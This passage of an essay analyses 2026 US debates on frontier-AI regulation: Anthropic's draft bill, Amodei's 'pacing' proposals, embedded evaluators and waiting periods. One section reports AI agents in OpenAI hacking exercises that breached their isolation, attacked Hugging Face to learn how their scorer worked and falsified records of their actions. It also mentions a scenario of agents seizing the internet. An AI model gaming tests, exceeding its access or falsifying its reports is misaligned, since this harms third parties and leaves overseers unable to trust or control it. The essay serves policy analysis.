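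| Later changes | Yearly review of the thresholds | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The department writes rules and can raise thresholds |

The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Its compute threshold was lower, and Hashim praised its provisions on security, automated AI research and containment failures. Mostly, though, he thought it read like the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". Anthropic's reaction to what happened in June is understandable, but a law written to protect it from an unfair government would also protect reckless companies when the government acts fairly.

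### Did Anthropic retreat?

Much of the draft came from the list of options Anthropic had published in June. That framework allowed legislators to send every blocking decision to a court, start with lighter rules, and let developers choose and pay their evaluators. On these points Anthropic picked the options that were easiest on developers.

On the power to stop a model, however, the draft was weaker than anything on the list. Under the June framework, the government could act on an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and an imminent danger only made the procedure faster. The October draft required imminent danger in every case. Suppose Alder's evaluator reports that people can often get past the safeguards on its virus-making model. Under the framework, the agency could take that report to court. Under the draft, it would also have to show that a catastrophe was close. Alder's lawyers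 could answer that nobody knew of any terrorist using the model, and by the time someone did, it might be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

The draft also dropped the idea that governments should be able to tighten the rules quickly, which was central to Amodei's answer to slow lawmaking. Because the draft blocked stronger state laws and gave the department no power to set standards, only another act of Congress could have strengthened its rules.

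The draft was weaker than the June framework, so by Anthropic's standard for preemption, it should not have overridden any state law.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post. He described the draft as a translation of the framework that a few congressional offices had wanted to see, and said it did not include everything the company hoped for. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He said the company would rewrite it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for catastrophic risk.

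He conceded less on blocking. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that the power "should be guarded against abuse", though the bar for using it should not be so high that no one ever does. Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident does ordinary harm, while a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards.

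Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, provided a court hears the case soon after the shutdown. A company that is shut down unnecessarily loses some weeks of sales and can resume when the order ends, but nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act also puts the shutdown before the hearing, although it could give developers a hearing much sooner than it does.

Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. Stanciuc, however, reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. The difference matters because export controls are the only power the government has used to take a frontier model offline.

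Amodei distanced himself from the text on 7 December, saying that he had not read it, that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and that the company had made mistakes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account may well be true, and it makes it less likely that he deliberately changed his position. But in October Anthropic's spokesperson had called the draft "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Lawmakers who read it would reasonably have taken it as Anthropic's position, and it proposed much less than his essay did.

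### Republicans, the White House and a possible veto

On 5 October Republican Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach", according to Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He noted that Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and called for more attention to how AI could defend the country.

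Moreno has found a real tension, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks, and it would be worse for Amodei to think there is a 25 percent chance of disaster and keep quiet. The letter matters more as a sign that warnings alone will not persuade every Republican whose vote a bill might need.

The White House had opposed new regulators from the start. In the spring, it told Congress in its policy framework to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. In June the administration took on a larger role in overseeing frontier models, but its officials still argued that more regulation would not make the country safer.

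Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. People who favor regulation will then run the committees, but Democrats will not have enough votes by themselves to overcome a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 of 100 votes for most bills, or to override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Trump would probably veto a bill that only adds duties for developers. A veto is less certain if the bill also overrides state AI rules, because he has asked Congress for a federal law that does this. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet that request, but he might still object to losing the power he used in June. Democrats may also be less willing to give up state laws once they control the agenda, so the election could lead to a bill with stronger rules that is harder to pass.

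In September, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the midterms, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. They could do this without the president. California used a subpoena to learn of dozens of undisclosed incidents at OpenAI, so such a committee could find out a good deal about what happens inside AI companies, though it could not order anyone to stop a release.

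### Is there a window of opportunity?

Amodei wrote in June that evidence of risk and public anger had opened "a window of opportunity" for legislation. Autumn polls support him on public opinion. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

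These are large majorities, and the agreement between parties is unusual. But a senator cannot tell from the answers which bill to support, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want tests for biological weapons, protection for jobs, fewer data centers, or all three. People can also tell a pollster they are concerned about something that will not affect how they vote.

Gun control shows that majority support is not enough to pass a law. In early 2013, after the massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. That April, a bipartisan amendment to expand the checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. AI regulation does not yet have an opponent as well organized as the gun lobby was, so its supporters have reason to act quickly.

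Lehane and Hashim disagree about whether to hurry with a weak bill. Lehane's advice to prefer action over perfection is sound if Congress or an agency can strengthen the law later. It is much worse advice for a bill like Anthropic's draft, which would have replaced the state laws and stayed unchanged until Congress acted again. Hashim feared that such a law would end the chance for stronger rules at a time when he expected states to pass them. A modest bill that left state laws in place would carry little of this risk, but Republicans would have less reason to vote for it.

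The record of these six months only partly supports Amodei's complaint about speed. Obernolte introduced a detailed bill that included a power to stop dangerous models 107 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Reaching agreement has been slower than drafting, and members of Congress and the companies they consulted are still divided over how much state law to override, who should decide whether to block a model, and how much to trust the executive branch with that decision. Meanwhile, at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can finish more than doubled between the bill's introduction and early December.

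## July to December 2026: from testing models to slowing their development

While Congress argued over how to test new models, Amodei decided that testing was not enough. In June he had written that governments might need stricter measures "perhaps relatively soon", but that they should not get ahead of current dangers. In September he asked AI companies to slow down. By the end of November he wanted a law that would let the government stop a company from training a model.

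Many employees of AI companies reached this view before Amodei did. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The letter noted that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

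### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that most alarmed Amodei began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

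The agents were trying to pass a test. Some of the exercises had accidentally been made impossible, and agents that got one of these often looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out which answers the automated scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had found them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

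The agents worked together impressively, though their motive was petty. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments whose results would help the group. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

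OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The investigation had limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They left much of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates, which excluded a later break-in to its own systems, and could redact anything not public. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The basic facts are probably sound, since they come largely from the messages of the agents under investigation, but the account of why those agents acted is less certain.

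One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and feared that it might be the last. California responded in November with its lawsuit, which relies on existing state laws. The suit may change how OpenAI runs its tests, but Amodei's main fear is a similar attack by more capable agents.

### Two reasons to slow down

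On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR's later findings at Anthropic support this, but Google DeepMind's October report does not.

Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He grants that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about more capable agents that are just as willing to ignore their instructions. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every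 frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

Amodei does not explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months, and taking over the entire internet is much harder than breaking into one company. Still, the attack is better evidence about loss of control than anything he had in June. Laboratory experiments had shown that models sometimes deceive people in contrived situations. In the attack, hundreds of agents acted together to do something their developer did not want, during ordinary work at a leading company.

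Amodei also changed his standard of proof between June, when he wanted rules for dangers that had already begun to appear, and September, when he asked for a slowdown because of what the next incident might look like. The September standard is more sensible for loss of control, and that was already true in June.

By pacing, Amodei does not mean that companies should stop training models. They should take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

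1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

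Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second is harder because, as Amodei notes, some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The obvious obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. There has been a little progress on the third, as the White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

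### Why not in 2023?

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their risks would have been like trying to learn human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He writes that today's models are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and they used that time well.

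This is a good argument about research on models. If developers can delay for long only once, they should do it when their models resemble the dangerous ones, provided they don't wait too long. But the argument applies poorly to other things a society might do with extra time, such as training evaluators, staffing an agency and passing a law, because these do not depend much on having a model worth studying.

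Amodei was also less opposed to slowing AI development in 2023 than his essay suggests. He told the Senate that July that a slowdown might be necessary.

### A "morally binding" accord

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who rarely agrees with Amodei in public, quickly endorsed the essay. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman promised that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea within hours, according to the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and then "Washington called it a hoax".

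Rivals who agree this readily to slow down may have reasons besides safety. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that support for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also help the leading companies by giving them time to deal with the backlogs that fast progress creates. This suspicion is fair, though companies are also more likely to follow a policy that suits them.

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia among the meeting's participants and reports four layers of oversight,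 with internal and external audits.

The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Its commitments could still become law later, an option the White House was reportedly considering (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

Amodei could claim partial success because the companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which resembles his first step. But the White House did not want to slow the companies down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

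If California wins its case against OpenAI, a company that signed the accord and then skipped its audits might also be sued for deception, though only after someone found out.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began in September by announcing that it would pay Accenture, a large consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no standards for the work existed yet.

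The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is more promising. According to a Ukrainian report (Syzov, 2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto the assessments METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

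METR has already used that freedom in its report on the speed of Anthropic's research, so outsiders know that something important is missing from it, although they still can't see what was left out.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with four assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

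Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, rejects the comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe penalties. He also predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of what they do will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the result to look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

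Karpf is right that METR has little power. It can publish a criticism, but it cannot fine Anthropic, delay a model or stop the company from ending the arrangement. His Enron example, however, shows that requiring outside scrutiny is not enough, because American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited. The audit failed partly because Enron chose and paid the auditor, which earned even more from selling Enron other services. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and by restricting the other services they could sell to companies they audited. A law requiring embedded evaluators could repeat the mistake unless it also settled who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work.

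On this test METR does better than Accenture, since it doesn't take payment for such assessments. Accenture has been a business partner of Anthropic since 2025, so it has a reason to keep its client happy. (It also began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, though it became independent before Enron's collapse.)

Karpf's larger complaint is about who decides. He believes that Amodei has a conscience, but he thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would set them aside whenever they got in its way. As evidence, he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares. A shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei would agree with that much, since he had asked governments to require his first step from other companies. At the end of November,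 he set out what a law should contain.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still rejects a pause. He considers it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

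- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** a government agency, or private testers that it licenses, must test each frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company must admit outside evaluators on roughly the terms Anthropic gave METR.
- **A speed limit:** a company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
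- **Pacing:** once models reach certain levels of ability, a company cannot train or release them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This fills the largest gap in the June proposals, though Representative Obernolte's July bill already covered training and internal use. Amodei also asks for a clear procedure to prevent the "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" that his company had complained of in June.

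He also changed course on state laws. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden many of them. Amodei now writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also writes that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

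| | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Faster AI research and the Hugging Face attack | AI that may soon be able to build its successors alone |
| What he wants to control | The release of dangerous models | The rate at which models improve | Training, internal use and release |
| Outside checks | Mandatory tests by a qualified third party | Evaluators inside each company | Both, required by law |
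| Slowing down | Not proposed | By agreement between companies, then countries | By law, starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own step | None on pace | Embedded evaluators | A 14-day wait and a delayed training run |

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) reports that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That is too sweeping, because some of the essay's sharpest critics support several of its principles. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) backs risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators without reservation. But people who want AI to slow down further were always likely to accept these measures. A cold response from conservatives matters more, since Democrats in the incoming Congress cannot overcome a Senate filibuster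 alone.

### How much time a waiting period gains

The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He does not want to ban the routine work on new models, much of which AI already does. He suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

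A company does not stop work during the wait, because it can carry on with its older model. Suppose the new model would let research go g times as fast as the old one does. A wait of w days then costs the company

w × (1 − 1/g) days

of research at the faster pace. If the new model speeds up research by a quarter, so that g is 1.25, a 90-day wait costs 18 days and a 14-day wait about 3. If it triples the speed, the costs are 60 days and about 9. The rule therefore does little when AI is a modest help to researchers and much more when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when Amodei thinks a brake is most necessary.

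Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and used a far more detailed model. In his median estimate, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses the uncertainty is large. The estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

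Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, which leaves a gray area because safety research often makes models more useful too. For example, Amodei co-wrote an early paper on training AI from human feedback, a method that researchers developed partly for safety and that later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

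The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says no actual or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Parekh reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to prevent misuse.

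Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September essay to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. Suppose, he writes, that AI is six generations of models away from escaping human control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic would then gain

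6 × 14 = 84 days

or less than three months. Even this is generous to Anthropic, because progress would not stop. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the postponed training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that this second figure is slightly too low.

Amodei replies that the 14 days are an experiment, which Anthropic may extend, and that six weeks is a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delayed training run also looks better given that staff used the time to fix 18,000 security problems, which makes the model harder to steal even if it hardly changes when the model arrives.

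These are reasonable points, but they do not explain why the company chose 14 days when Amodei recommends at least 60. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors expected the slowdown to cost much.

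Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks a leading company can influence the others by example, and that Anthropic would lose this influence if it dropped out. Mowshowitz answers that a company racing to the front also makes the others race. Lifland goes further than Amodei and wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible, using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead will last. If he is right, 14 or even 90 days would be far too short.

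### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once made a stronger promise than any of these. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

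On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's second essay, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

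Amodei can fairly answer that Anthropic has now delayed a training run without being forced to, which is more than many companies with firmer promises have done. He also writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he presents the November measures as experiments that Anthropic hopes to formalize. Until it does, it can drop them more easily than it dropped its 2023 promise, and for the same reason, which is that its competitors have not slowed down. The February decision is therefore better evidence for Amodei's five principles than anything he says about them, because it shows that a company can drop its own promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, which it cannot do with a law.
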